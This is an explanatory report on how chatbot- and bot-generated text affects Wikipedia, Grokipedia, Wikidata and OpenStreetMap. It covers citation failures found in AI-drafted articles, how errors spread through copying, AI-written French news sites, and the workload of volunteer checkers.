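The most thorough check comes from Wiki Education, whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how the organisation ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

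They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the articles, about 12, had any. More than two thirds, at least 119, failed verification because they attributed information to a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain it. One such sentence might be enough to fail an article, but in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true, because the model could have learned it from a reliable book and attached the wrong footnote. The checker can't tell from the footnote whether this happened, so they have to research the claim from scratch or delete it.

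The staff moved recent articles back to sandboxes, the pages where editors practise and draft. If a subject was notable but most of the text failed, they cut the article down to a stub. They proposed deleting articles they thought could not be fixed, but other editors objected to several of these proposals and removed them. The clean-up took far longer than the participants had probably spent writing the articles.

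The study has no comparison group, since nobody checked a sample of the 2,900 unflagged articles in the same way. Students who write without chatbots also misread sources and misplace footnotes, so the study can't show how much of the failure rate is due to chatbots. But ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain articles in which almost every citation fails. The results also apply mainly to text pasted from a chatbot, because a participant who had checked and rewritten the draft would have been less likely to be flagged.

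Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that verifiability was still the main problem in the first half of 2026. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff now remove it and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. Participants who can do this may restore it.

At the September panel, Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he could always find some way that flagged student text failed the verifiability standard. One bad footnote is enough to fail that standard, and neither speaker gave a failure rate for the newer models.

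### Claims that nobody can confirm or refute

A much larger test also found that unsupported claims were far more common than provably false ones. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. For a sample of these articles, a second model extracted up to ten factual claims from each and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject.

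Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%. About 98% of the settled claims were therefore right. The model's overall accuracy would be almost 99% if all the unsettled claims were true, and 68% if they were all false.

The low share of contradicted claims probably understates how many are false, because reference works rarely mention things that didn't happen. An invented award will almost always be counted as unsettled, since biographies don't list prizes their subjects never won. Many of the unsettled claims may be true details that Wikipedia leaves out, but the inventions are probably among them too.

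The model did worse on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, which made up 43% of those it chose to write about. For these, Saeed and Razniewski compared the claims with 133 selected websites, such as other encyclopedias and government sites. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims. This matters for Wikipedia because new articles are about subjects it doesn't yet cover, and it already covers most of the easiest ones.

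### Fewer footnotes, and more axes to grind

Brooks and colleagues compared all new English articles from August 2024 with the 207 that at least one of their detectors flagged. The flagged articles had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, against 0.97 overall, and about a fifth as many links to other articles per word.

The real gap in footnotes is probably wider than measured. The false-alarm rates in the previous section imply that people wrote about 68 of the 207 flagged articles. If those 68 had the usual 0.97 footnotes per sentence, the other 139 averaged about 0.52. The gap was smaller in French and German, and the flagged Italian articles had slightly more footnotes than average, perhaps because many were translations that kept the original's references.

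The researchers then looked at the page histories of the 45 English articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight advertised small businesses, websites and the like. One described an English country estate that was for sale. The administrator who deleted the article noted that almost all its reference links were dead, and that one was labelled "fictional".

Another eight articles pushed a political viewpoint. One user wrote five of them, all on contentious moments in Albanian history. This user changed the result of a conflict in an existing article from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and an hour later created a machine-written article about an uprising in the same place.

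These 16 articles don't prove that chatbots make contributors less honest, because the researchers did not inspect unflagged new articles in the same way, and people were advertising on Wikipedia long before ChatGPT. But chatbots do let advertisers write in a neutral, encyclopedic tone without the practice it used to take.

Some of the 45 articles looked good. Their creators seemed to know a narrow field, such as snakes, fungi or Indian cooking, and to use a model as a writing tool. These articles were often well organised, with high-quality citations. But Brooks and colleagues did not report checking whether the citations supported the text, and Wiki Education's staff found that good-looking citations often didn't.

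### Grokipedia

On Wikipedia, other editors can correct or delete what a chatbot wrote. On Grokipedia, an encyclopedia produced almost entirely by a language model, readers can suggest changes but can't make them. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased to the left. According to Musk, quoted in PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025), his team told the company's model, Grok, to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles, research each subject on the internet, and "add, modify and delete".

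The first version of Grokipedia was largely a rewrite of Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded almost all of it for *What did Elon change?* and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Other articles were copied without a notice. The article on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Grok made the heaviest changes to articles that Wikipedia's software rates highly and left more of the low-rated ones nearly unchanged.

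A copied sentence is as accurate as Wikipedia's, so the additions are a better test of the model. Tuquero found that these often had no citation, or one that didn't support them. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok had added that her father died in May 2021. The footnote led to a ranking of indie rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive. Copying could also remove support that had been there: the article on "Monday" matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but had dropped all 22 references. (Tuquero's article later needed a correction itself, because it had wrongly accused Grokipedia of a mistake about the Nobel Prize ceremony.)

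Grokipedia also cites different sources than Wikipedia does. At launch, 5.5% of its articles cited at least one site that English Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, nine times the share on Wikipedia. Part of this gap is due to length, since longer articles with more footnotes have more chances to include a bad source. Blacklisted sites made up only about one in a thousand of Grokipedia's citations, though that was still nearly four times the share on Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis also counted 1,050 links to people's conversations with Grok. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

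*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated October 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,000 of the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most often, using versions collected in September 2026.

| Average per article, or share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations | 337 | 258 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
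| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.6% | about 10% |

User-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, made up almost five times as large a share on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

Triedman and Mantzarlis had found the reverse for academic sources: 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, against two of Wikipedia's. The two studies counted differently. Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, or without any link. A ranking of websites misses these citations, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified them according to the book cited. They also looked at a later version of Grokipedia and at Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles, which are probably better sourced than the rest. Neither study checked whether the sources supported the text.

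There is less evidence on accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini write articles on about 1,000 heavily edited subjects from memory. These scored higher than Grokipedia's articles for factual accuracy, although their wording was only about half as similar to Wikipedia's as Grokipedia's was. The scores came from an automated judge, which may have penalised Grokipedia for true details that were missing from the judge's reference texts.

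A few people have also checked the Grokipedia articles about themselves. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in 5,600 words. Wikipedia's article on him is about 700 words long and has no errors, whereas Grokipedia's error rate would give it four. Only seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up, including an award from Manhattan College. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, with a baseball player of the same name. The software developer Tim Bray (2025) reported significant errors in every paragraph of his article. These people know their subject better than any outside checker could, but they are too few to give an error rate for the whole site.

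Grokipedia also largely stopped accepting changes in April 2026 and didn't resume updates until late September. In between, Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson, whose report Masnick (2026) quotes on the technology site Techdirt, suggested adding SpaceX's June stock-market listing to the company's article. Other users had already suggested it, some the day after the listing, and all the requests were still waiting for review.

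### The case for Grokipedia

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has become one of its critics, gave the new encyclopedia's article about him a C in *Grokipedia*, a review from launch week. Most of the mistakes were minor, though Grok had invented the claim that his family was only nominally religious. He considered a C impressive for a first version, and argued that an encyclopedia free to use many kinds of sources can offer richer detail. A year later, Adair would have given the writing a D.

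Sanger also asked ChatGPT to rate the introductions of articles on 11 controversial topics from 1 (neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. He stresses that this was not a scientific study, and that he had originally picked the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias. Wikipedia might well have the lower average on topics picked by a critic of Grokipedia.

Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compares Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography reads as if its author were more conservative than the author of Wikipedia's. The same is true for only about half of Democrats. Grokipedia's articles tend to lean towards their subjects' own politics rather than favour one party. On both sites, more conservative politicians have biographies that seem to be written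 by more conservative authors, but the relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia. A reader who looked up only conservatives would find Grokipedia slanted to the right, one who looked up only the most liberal politicians would find it slanted to the left, and neither would find it more neutral than Wikipedia.

The claim about richer detail is better supported. Despite his complaints, Adair thinks Grokipedia's articles often contain facts and context that Wikipedia's lack. Wikipedia's article about him is correct, but it gives too much space to trivial events and too little to larger ones, and it includes no criticism of his work.

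### Newer models and useful help

In 2025 Reeves and Simperl judged that editors could not yet use language models to generate content "effectively and responsibly". Models have become much more capable since, and Ross's remarks suggest that wrong facts and irrelevant sources are now less of a problem than facts cited to sources that don't support them. Nobody seems to have repeated the check of 178 articles on text from 2026 models, so we don't know how much they have improved. Grokipedia is a poor guide to the improvement, because some of what Adair read in November may have come from a version of Grok many months old.

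There is better evidence that models help with the work before and after writing. In autumn 2025, seven of Wiki Education's classes asked students to fill in an anonymous survey whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia assignment. In 87% of the 102 responses, students described AI as helpful. They used it to spot missing sections, find sources they had overlooked, learn which database held a journal article, and compare a draft with the assignment's requirements. None reported using it to draft text, which they had been told in training not to do. The survey measured students' satisfaction rather than whether the suggestions were right, and some students said part of the output was irrelevant.

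An irrelevant suggestion does little harm at that stage, because the student opens the source and rejects it. The same mistake in a footnote stays in the article until somebody checks it. The model's omissions are harder to notice. Wunsch finds that chatbots tend to suggest free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship, a pattern similar to that in Grokipedia's citations. A student who relies on chatbots may therefore never learn that the standard work on a subject exists.

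Models can also help find the unsupported citations they produce. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources and picks out likely mismatches. Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup told IEEE Spectrum that the tool makes mistakes too, so a person still has to read the source before deleting anything.

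## How do errors spread through a commons?

A wrong footnote in one article misleads only the people who read that article. The error does more damage when a program repeats it across thousands of pages, or when another site copies it and an editor then cites the copy as evidence. Checkers catch some of these errors, but because many of them consult the same few sources, they catch fewer than you would expect from their number.

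### One fault in thousands of pages

A person's mistake usually affects one page, but a program can repeat the same error across many. Most of the defective town articles by Rambot, a Wikipedia bot, came from one error in its data set. According to Wikipedia's history of its bots, that error corrupted around 2,000 new articles, or about 6% of those Rambot wrote.

A shared fault can also be much easier to repair. Suppose volunteers had written the same 33,932 articles by hand and made 2,000 unrelated mistakes, and that each month there is a 1% chance that a reader notices and corrects a given mistake. After a year, about 1,770 mistakes would remain. If the 2,000 pages share one fault instead, readers will notice it on about 20 pages in the first month. Only one reader has to tell the operator, who can then find and rewrite the other pages with a script. At Rambot's original speed, the rewriting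 would take about ten hours.

This assumes that somebody reports the fault instead of quietly fixing one page, that the script doesn't overwrite what people have added since, and that the operator is still available. Johansson answered complaints about Lsjbot. In a discussion on the Cebuano Wikipedia (2018), a user wanted the Greek place name Kalo Chorio changed to a single word. Johansson replied ten days later that Greek Wikipedia and Wikidata both wrote it as two, and asked for a source. Another user then reported several circular redirects, most of them Lsjbot's. Now that the bot is retired, somebody else would have to write a program to repair such faults.

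Some shared faults cannot be corrected automatically. In 2001 and 2002, contributors imported about 300 entries from Easton's Bible Dictionary, which was then a century old. The entries were biased, out of date and full of pedantic Victorian prose. Somebody who knew the subject had to correct each one.

ClueBot II created asteroid stubs in 2008 whose data stayed the same while NASA kept updating its database. Other bots changed the stubs' tags, linked them to the Japanese edition and corrected their style. The page histories must have looked busy, but editors took about four years to undo the stubs' creation. According to one account in Wikipedia's bot history, the stubs were by then "an out of date, broken, copy of the NASA website".

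Chatbots can produce errors that are as widespread as those a bot makes but as scattered as those people make. *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (Polygnotus, 2026) describes footnotes to which ChatGPT added identifiers from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The paper named in the title was cited in a list of Chicago's tallest buildings, and a 1975 paper on a sedative and sexual disorders was cited in an article about a fish.

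These identifiers are whole numbers, and there are tens of millions of them, so an invented one will often lead to a real paper. A program that looks for dead links won't catch these errors. The wrong number also differs from article to article, and no operator has a list of the affected pages.

### How many errors survive copying

Copying gives people a chance to catch an error as well as to spread it. Suppose that each copying step catches an error with chance *c*. The error gets through one step with chance 1 − c, and through *n* steps with chance

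(1 − c)<sup>n</sup>

The table starts with 1,000 errors and shows how many are left.

| Chance of catching an error at each step | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 125 | 31 |
| 20% | 800 | 512 | 328 |
| 5% | 950 | 857 | 774 |

When the chance of catching an error at each step falls from 50% to 5%, the share of errors that survive one step rises from 50% to 95%, but the share that survive five steps rises about twenty-five-fold, from 3% to 77%. A long chain of people therefore protects well against errors only if those people are fairly careful. Fluent machine-written prose probably lowers the chance that they catch an error.

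An error on one page can also multiply. If each page with the error leads to *k* copies at the next step, and checkers catch a fraction *c* of those copies, the average number of bad copies after *n* steps is (k(1 − c))<sup>n</sup>. With two copies per page, checkers have to catch more than half of the errors for the number to shrink. With 20 copies per page, they have to catch more than 95%, which would be hard for the volunteers who maintain Wikidata, where one entry can supply dozens of language editions.

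### From a place-name database to a map

Lsjbot took its places from the GeoNames database. According to *Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data*, GeoNames merges data from multiple sources and lets users edit the result. Some users have abused this. In June 2024, GlutenFreeGrapes (2024) complained on the GeoNames forum about joke settlements, oddly named locations in Brazoria County, and New York attractions that somebody had entered a second time as populated places. Nobody has shown that Lsjbot copied these entries, and it had largely stopped by then, but any later program that imports the database could still copy them.

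The spread of errors is better documented for two parks in Brooklyn. In *How should we deal with a feature that was double-mapped*, J asked fellow contributors to OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw, what to do about a park that was on the map twice and had two Wikidata entries. A contributor named Minh explained that the second entry probably came from the Cebuano edition of Wikipedia. Wikidata began as a place to link articles on the same subject in different languages, so at one point it took in every Wikipedia article, including the Cebuano stubs on American parks. The edition's few editors had not yet got far in removing duplicates.

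A third entry turned out to be wrong as well.

| Wikidata entry | Apparent origin | Park it described |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hook Park | English Wikipedia, which uses the common name | Red Hook Park |
| Red Hook Recreational Area | A Cebuano stub based on the US government's register of place names, which uses the official name | Red Hook Park again |
| "Red Hook Park" | A Cebuano stub based on GeoNames, which had the wrong name | Coffey Park |

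*Conflations and duplications in Wikidata items* (Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2023) calls two entries about one thing a "duplication" and one entry about two things a "conflation". The entries for two Brooklyn parks had both problems, because somebody had merged the misnamed entry for Coffey Park into the entry for the real Red Hook Park.

In 2009 an import of the same government register added a point called Red Hook Recreational Area to the map, although volunteers had already drawn the park. In 2017 a mapper linked the drawn park to its proper Wikidata entry. Three years later the same mapper linked the imported point to the duplicate entry. The names matched, so the link must have looked right, but they matched because both records came from the register.

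To fix this, contributors had to merge the two parks on the map, merge two Wikidata entries, separate and rename the third, and rename a Cebuano article. J knew the area well but described the Wikidata part as "outside my skillset". GeoNames still had the wrong name for Coffey Park afterwards, so a new import could bring the mistake back.

The name of Coffey Park passed from GeoNames to a Cebuano stub and then to Wikidata, and there is no sign that anybody compared it with the actual park along the way. For a step that a program carries out without review, *c* is practically zero, so the *n* in the formula should count only checks. Counting every copy would make this chain look safer than it was.

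Nobody knows how many such entries Wikidata has. One mapper in the discussion was wrong to infer over six million duplicates from the Cebuano edition's six million articles, because many of their subjects have no other entry to duplicate. Another mapper had found Croatian islets that only the Cebuano edition covers, and was glad to have something to link to. A contributor warned against deleting every link to a Cebuano-only entry, because sometimes there really are two places.

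Pellizzari di San Girolamo instead counted a symptom, which is when one Wikidata entry has two identifiers from the same outside catalogue or two entries share one identifier. For VIAF, a catalogue of names that libraries use, there were 70,566 such conflicts among 3.2 million entries in August 2023, or about 2.2%. For PubMed papers, the rate was 0.2%. Errors in the outside catalogue cause some of these conflicts. The method would also miss a pair like the two Red Hook entries if only one of them had an identifier from the register.

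Wikidata's editors have worried much more about duplication than about conflation. Bots had created 60% of its entries by July 2023, and over a hundred requests to run a bot mention duplicates, while only three mention conflation. Even so, in 2018 the editors turned down a proposal to set a maximum duplicate rate for bots. I would worry more about conflation. Merging two entries is automatic once somebody starts it, but separating them means sorting the names, facts and links by hand, and in the meantime a bot may have copied the mixture elsewhere.

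### When Wikipedia becomes its own source

The two Red Hook records seemed to confirm each other, although they had the same origin. Footnotes can mislead in the same way. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added to the English Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up. British newspapers and a book from a university press repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of the newspapers as evidence. Editors call this kind of circular sourcing "citogenesis", a word from a 2011 comic by Randall Munroe. The claim eventually became arguably true, since people had started using the name.

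An editor who checked that footnote would have found the name in the newspaper, as the verifiability rule requires. A better test is to look up when the claim first appeared in the page history and then ask for an older source. No newspaper article from before July 2008 would have supported this claim.

The survival formula fails in such cases because it assumes that each check is independent of the others. Take 1,000 errors again, with five people checking them, and suppose that 300 of the errors also appear in the reference work that all five use. None of the five will catch those. If each person catches five out of seven of the rest, the first person finds 500 errors, so *c* looks like 50% and the formula predicts 31 survivors after all five checks. In fact 301 survive. In general, if *s* is the share of errors that the common source also contains, and *d* is the chance of catching any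 other error, the share that survives is

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)<sup>n</sup>

This never falls below *s*, however many checkers there are. Somebody with a different book, or somebody who has been to the park, helps more than another hundred people with the same book.

Johansson's answer about Kalo Chorio had a mild form of this weakness. Greek Wikipedia is a sensible place to look up a Greek name, but Wikidata's spelling may well have come from there, in which case the second source added nothing to the first.

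Chatbots make a loop harder to trace because they reword what they learned and often give no source or the wrong one. Nobody seems to have documented a complete loop from Wikipedia through a chatbot and back as clearly as the coati's, though parts of one are easy to find. For example, an editor who cites Grokipedia may indirectly be citing the Wikipedia article that Grok adapted.

Errors from language models have also reached the kind of source that Wikipedia's editors trust most. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes them as entering the permanent body of knowledge. The AI Incident Database includes the example of "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that has appeared in scientific papers. It seems to have come from a digitisation error that joined unrelated words. Researchers traced its appearance in the papers to contaminated training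 data, so the error apparently passed into language models and then into journals, which an encyclopedia editor could have cited as respectable sources for the phrase.

### News sites written by AI

A newspaper that copies a mistake from Wikipedia has journalists who might have caught it, but many French-language "news" sites have none. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news outlet Next, began to notice these sites early in 2024. He told The Media Online that some of their articles were translations from sites such as Politico and Euronews, and others were AI paraphrases of real journalists' work, written so that they wouldn't count as duplicates. Some articles are made up, according to Press Gazette. The owners are mostly search-ranking specialists who earn money from advertising or from links that raise other sites in search results.

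Manach knew of about 75 such sites in May 2024. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint statement by Next and Wikimédia France, puts the number at 1,000 in January 2025 and nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Part of this growth must reflect more people looking. Next offers a browser extension that warns readers about the sites it has identified and lets them report others, and it has received over 5,000 reports. But the sites have found an audience. GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of French people visit at least some of a group of 232 sites that Google's Discover feed or Microsoft's MSN portal had recommended, up from about 25% six months earlier.

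LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that French Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites in Next's database. Those sites make up about 11% of the database and average 14 references each.

Next's staff identify the sites by eye. In 2025 Next gave volunteers a list of just over 800 sites that Wikipedia cited, and the volunteers found no false positives. If they checked all 800, the false positive rate is unlikely to be much above 0.4%, which would mean about eight of the 2,187 sites. But the database has grown a great deal since that test, and the newer entries may be less reliable.

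The 30,000 figure is a count of references, not of false statements, and no one has published how many of the statements are wrong. A paraphrase of a sound Euronews report may be accurate, in which case the best repair is to find and cite the original.

Editors can expose most bad chatbot citations by opening the source and looking for the claim. A citation to an AI-written news page can pass this check because the page may contain the claim. The editor then has to ask where the page got it, but these sites imitate the look and language of the press. Six sites that paraphrase one report can also look like six independent sources. If the report was wrong, or the first site invented it, all six are wrong.

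Because the references come from a limited number of sites, editors can judge each site once and apply the verdict to every footnote that cites it, much as a bot's operator can fix one fault on many pages. They still have to deal with each cited sentence, because removing the footnote leaves the claim in place without support.

French volunteers are working through 31 of the sites in December 2026, one each day. At the average of 14 references per site, that would remove about 430 of the 30,000 references, or many more if the volunteers picked the most-cited sites. At one site a day, the remaining 2,156 sites would take almost six years. According to Truong, people add such sources to articles every day.

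## What happens to the people who check and correct?

The Cebuano edition has about 25,000 articles for each of its 245 active users, so it would take even longer to check than the French news footnotes. If each of them checked ten articles a day, checking every article once would take nearly seven years. Ten a day is generous, since one edit a month is enough to count as active.

| Edition | Articles per active user | Days for one pass at ten checks a day |
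|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 24,964 | 2,496 |
| Waray | 15,838 | 1,584 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 1,644 | 164 |
| Swedish | 567 | 57 |
| Vietnamese | 324 | 32 |

Bots started most of the Vietnamese articles too, but that edition has enough people to get through them in about a month.

Let *A* be the number of pages that arrive each day, *E* the number of editors, and *c* the number of pages each editor can check in a day. Then

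daily change in unchecked pages = A − E × c

The backlog grows whenever more pages are added each day (A) than editors can check (E × c). If each editor checked ten pages a day, 245 editors could check 2,450. Lsjbot was adding about 5,500 Cebuano articles a day in 2016 and 2017, so even that many editors would have fallen behind by about 3,000 pages a day. Pages also need rechecking, because people vandalise them and facts change. Checking each Cebuano article once every two years would take 838 editors, even if nobody added another page.

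The model is crude because it treats all pages as equally worth checking, although hardly anyone reads most of the Cebuano stubs. It also leaves out the shortcut of checking a template bot's database instead of its pages.

Korean Wikipedia has recently had a backlog of this kind. It has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors, so each contributor has roughly four times as many articles to look after. Between May 2025 and late February 2026, WikiVault's 55 users created 7,607 articles, or about 26 a day. Lsjbot created articles two hundred times faster, but the average WikiVault edit added 23 kilobytes of text and markup, which takes far longer to check than a stub.

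Some users compared each draft closely with the English original. One user told Song and colleagues that they usually published at once and added the article to a personal queue for review. Another said that 3,366 articles were waiting in the category for unreviewed translations, which may include some made without WikiVault. Editors organised extra reviewing, which amounts to raising E × c. When the backlog persisted, they lowered A by setting a daily limit for each user from 23 February 2026.

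### Whether ready-made content attracts editors

Ramsey and Johansson both hoped that their bots' articles would bring in more editors. OpenStreetMap contributors disagreed about whether importing data would have a similar effect. Some feared that too much importing would hurt a local community's growth, while others expected an import to kick-start it, according to *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"* (Ramm, 2017), a message to the project's mailing list. Ramm wrote that this had until then been largely a matter of belief.

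Nagaraj's *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* (2021), the paper that prompted the message, studies the effects of an oversight when OpenStreetMap imported a map of the United States from the Census Bureau. About 60% of counties got the complete map, and the others got less complete versions. Nagaraj compared what people later added to the two groups, using more than 350 million contributions by more than 577,000 contributors.

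Counties with the complete map received significantly fewer later contributions, and their contributors were less active. Their maps also tended to be lower quality in the long run. Nagaraj suggests that people who find the basic map already drawn have less chance to feel it is theirs. However, the fuller import benefited densely populated cities and did not discourage the most committed users.

Counties differ widely in population, but that would distort the comparison only if the oversight was related to population. A before-and-after study of places where volunteers chose to import data would be much weaker, because enthusiastic mappers might have picked places that were about to grow anyway.

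The exception for cities fits what happened to Rambot's articles on Syracuse and Darwin. But every county in Nagaraj's comparison had some imported data, so he compared heavier seeding with lighter seeding, and he finds that basic information generally encourages people to add more. A three-sentence stub may be closer to the less complete map, because it leaves nearly the whole article to write, while a complete street map leaves a casual contributor little to draw.

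A bot-written stub can still remove a reason to start writing, because it turns links to the article from red to blue. Red links mark missing articles on Wikipedia, and one Korean editor told Song and colleagues that seeing them creates an urge to fill the gaps.

The WikiVault study measured how people edit machine-drafted articles after they appear. It matched 4,360 articles that editors had created with the tool to others from the same week, on the same broad topic, that also had an English counterpart. In the week after creation, people were 1.9 percentage points less likely to edit the WikiVault articles. In later weeks the differences were less than one point. People were 13.6 points more likely to cut text from the WikiVault articles in the week of creation, and 2 points more likely the following week.

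When editors used WikiVault on an existing article, the chance of another human edit rose by 8.2 percentage points in the following week, but the effect was gone within a month. Some of those edits may have come from the same editor tidying up. The drafts therefore neither attracted a lasting group of new contributors nor put many off. However, these drafts were long translations in an active edition, and stubs in an edition with 80 active users could well have a different effect.

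### Bots that revert vandalism

Maintenance bots add checks without adding editors. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 2012 ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month on English Wikipedia, typically within five seconds. Doing the same work by hand would take more than 130 volunteers, each reverting ten acts of vandalism a day.

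ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated the outages as natural experiments. Edits took almost twice as long to be reverted while the bot was down. Other editors and programs initially reverted a smaller share of the edits from those periods, but they caught up later. So the English edition could manage without the bot, but readers were exposed to vandalism for longer. The volunteers who took over presumably had less time for other work. An edition with few patrollers might not have caught up.

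The more serious complaint about such software is that it drives away new editors. The number of people making at least five edits a month on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker and colleagues asked whether the community was rejecting people it should have kept. Without seeing the dates, raters judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They counted a newcomer as desirable if the edits were useful or at least well meant.

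The share of newcomers who were desirable held steady from 2006, so a drop in the quality of newcomers can't explain the decline. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover.

Those reverts can account for only part of the fall. Even if no reverted newcomer ever came back, the increase in the share of newcomers reverted, from 6.1% to 18.2%, would have lowered survival from 25.6% to about 22.3%, which is roughly a quarter of the actual drop. Deleted articles and later reverts would account for some more of it. But the researchers' statistical model shows newcomers becoming less likely to stay each year for reasons unrelated to rejection in the first session.

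Automated tools can explain even less of the initial drop. They accounted for almost none of the reverts of desirable newcomers in 2006 and 40% by 2010, but survival had already fallen by early 2007. The tools may have helped to keep it low. Among desirable newcomers, the use of a tool cut the odds of staying by 88% beyond the effect of the revert itself. That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 99%. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the use of a tool cut the odds by about half, with a much narrower margin of error, but that sample included vandals.

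The tools include bots, but people operated most of them. Huggle shows its user one suspicious edit after another, to approve or revert with a click. Twinkle adds similar buttons to the ordinary web page. When a reverted newcomer tried to discuss the revert on the article's talk page, Huggle users replied 7% of the time and Twinkle users 53%, almost as often as editors who reverted by hand (56%). Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot, which could not reply. Being ignored may have discouraged newcomers more than the involvement of software did.

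Software also affects which edits volunteers reject. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) looks at the scores Wikipedia uses to flag edits as likely to be damaging. Volunteers reverted about 47% of edits that scored just above the threshold for a flag and 25% of those just below it, though the two groups were nearly identical in quality. They may have missed bad edits that had no flag, or judged flagged ones more harshly.

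Checking contributions doesn't have to drive people away. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examines 17 Wikipedia language editions that adopted a system for reviewing certain editors' changes before readers see them. The system made newcomers very slightly less likely to return and had little effect on the quality of contributions. An unexplained revert may discourage a newcomer more than waiting for approval.

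### Checking text from language models

Editors have never read every source behind every new article. They used the writing, structure and footnotes to help decide how closely to check an article, and chatbots can now imitate all three.

Suppose half of new articles are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones read well. An editor who sees a well-written article can then be 82% confident that it is sound. If chatbots raise the share of unsound articles that read well to 90%, that confidence drops to 50%, the same as before reading the article. The editor then has to check the sources, so *c* falls even if the number of new articles stays the same.

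On English Wikipedia, volunteers organise much of the checking through WikiProject AI Cleanup, which they started in 2023. They tag suspect articles and maintain a public list of signs of machine writing, such as stock phrases and leftover chatbot replies. The list helps them choose what to check, but people can edit out the signs without fixing the facts. The volunteers still have to find and read the cited works.

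How long it takes to check an article's citations depends on how bad the article is. Suppose an article has 30 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and an editor stops at the first one that fails. The editor will finish in five minutes if the first citation fails, but will need two and a half hours if none do.

| Share of citations that fail | Average checking time | Chance that all 30 pass |
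|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 minutes | practically none |
| 20% | 25 minutes | 0.1% |
| 5% | 79 minutes | 21% |
| None | 150 minutes | 100% |

A chatbot can write such an article in a minute or two, so checking takes longer than writing in every row. Terrible articles are quick to reject, while those that turn out to be mostly or entirely right take the longest to check. As models make fewer mistakes, readers are better off, but an editor spends longer finding each remaining mistake. Repairing an article instead of rejecting it takes at least the full 150 minutes whatever the failure rate, which helps explain why Wiki Education's clean-up took so long.

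If the person using the model checks the draft properly, the total work need not be greater than writing the article by hand. OKA's paid translators spent about nine hours on each article. Problems arise when contributors publish unchecked drafts and leave the checking to strangers. Newcomers are especially likely to do this, because they may not yet know what a proper check involves. Research that Song and colleagues summarise calls this a "paradox of participation", because a chatbot lets newcomers attempt difficult tasks before they have learned to judge the results.

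The same tools can help recruit editors. One newcomer told Song and colleagues that without WikiVault he might have dropped out while learning Wikipedia's technical conventions. A mentor had recommended the tool after discussing his mistakes with him. But few of its users were newcomers. Nearly 80% had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying it.

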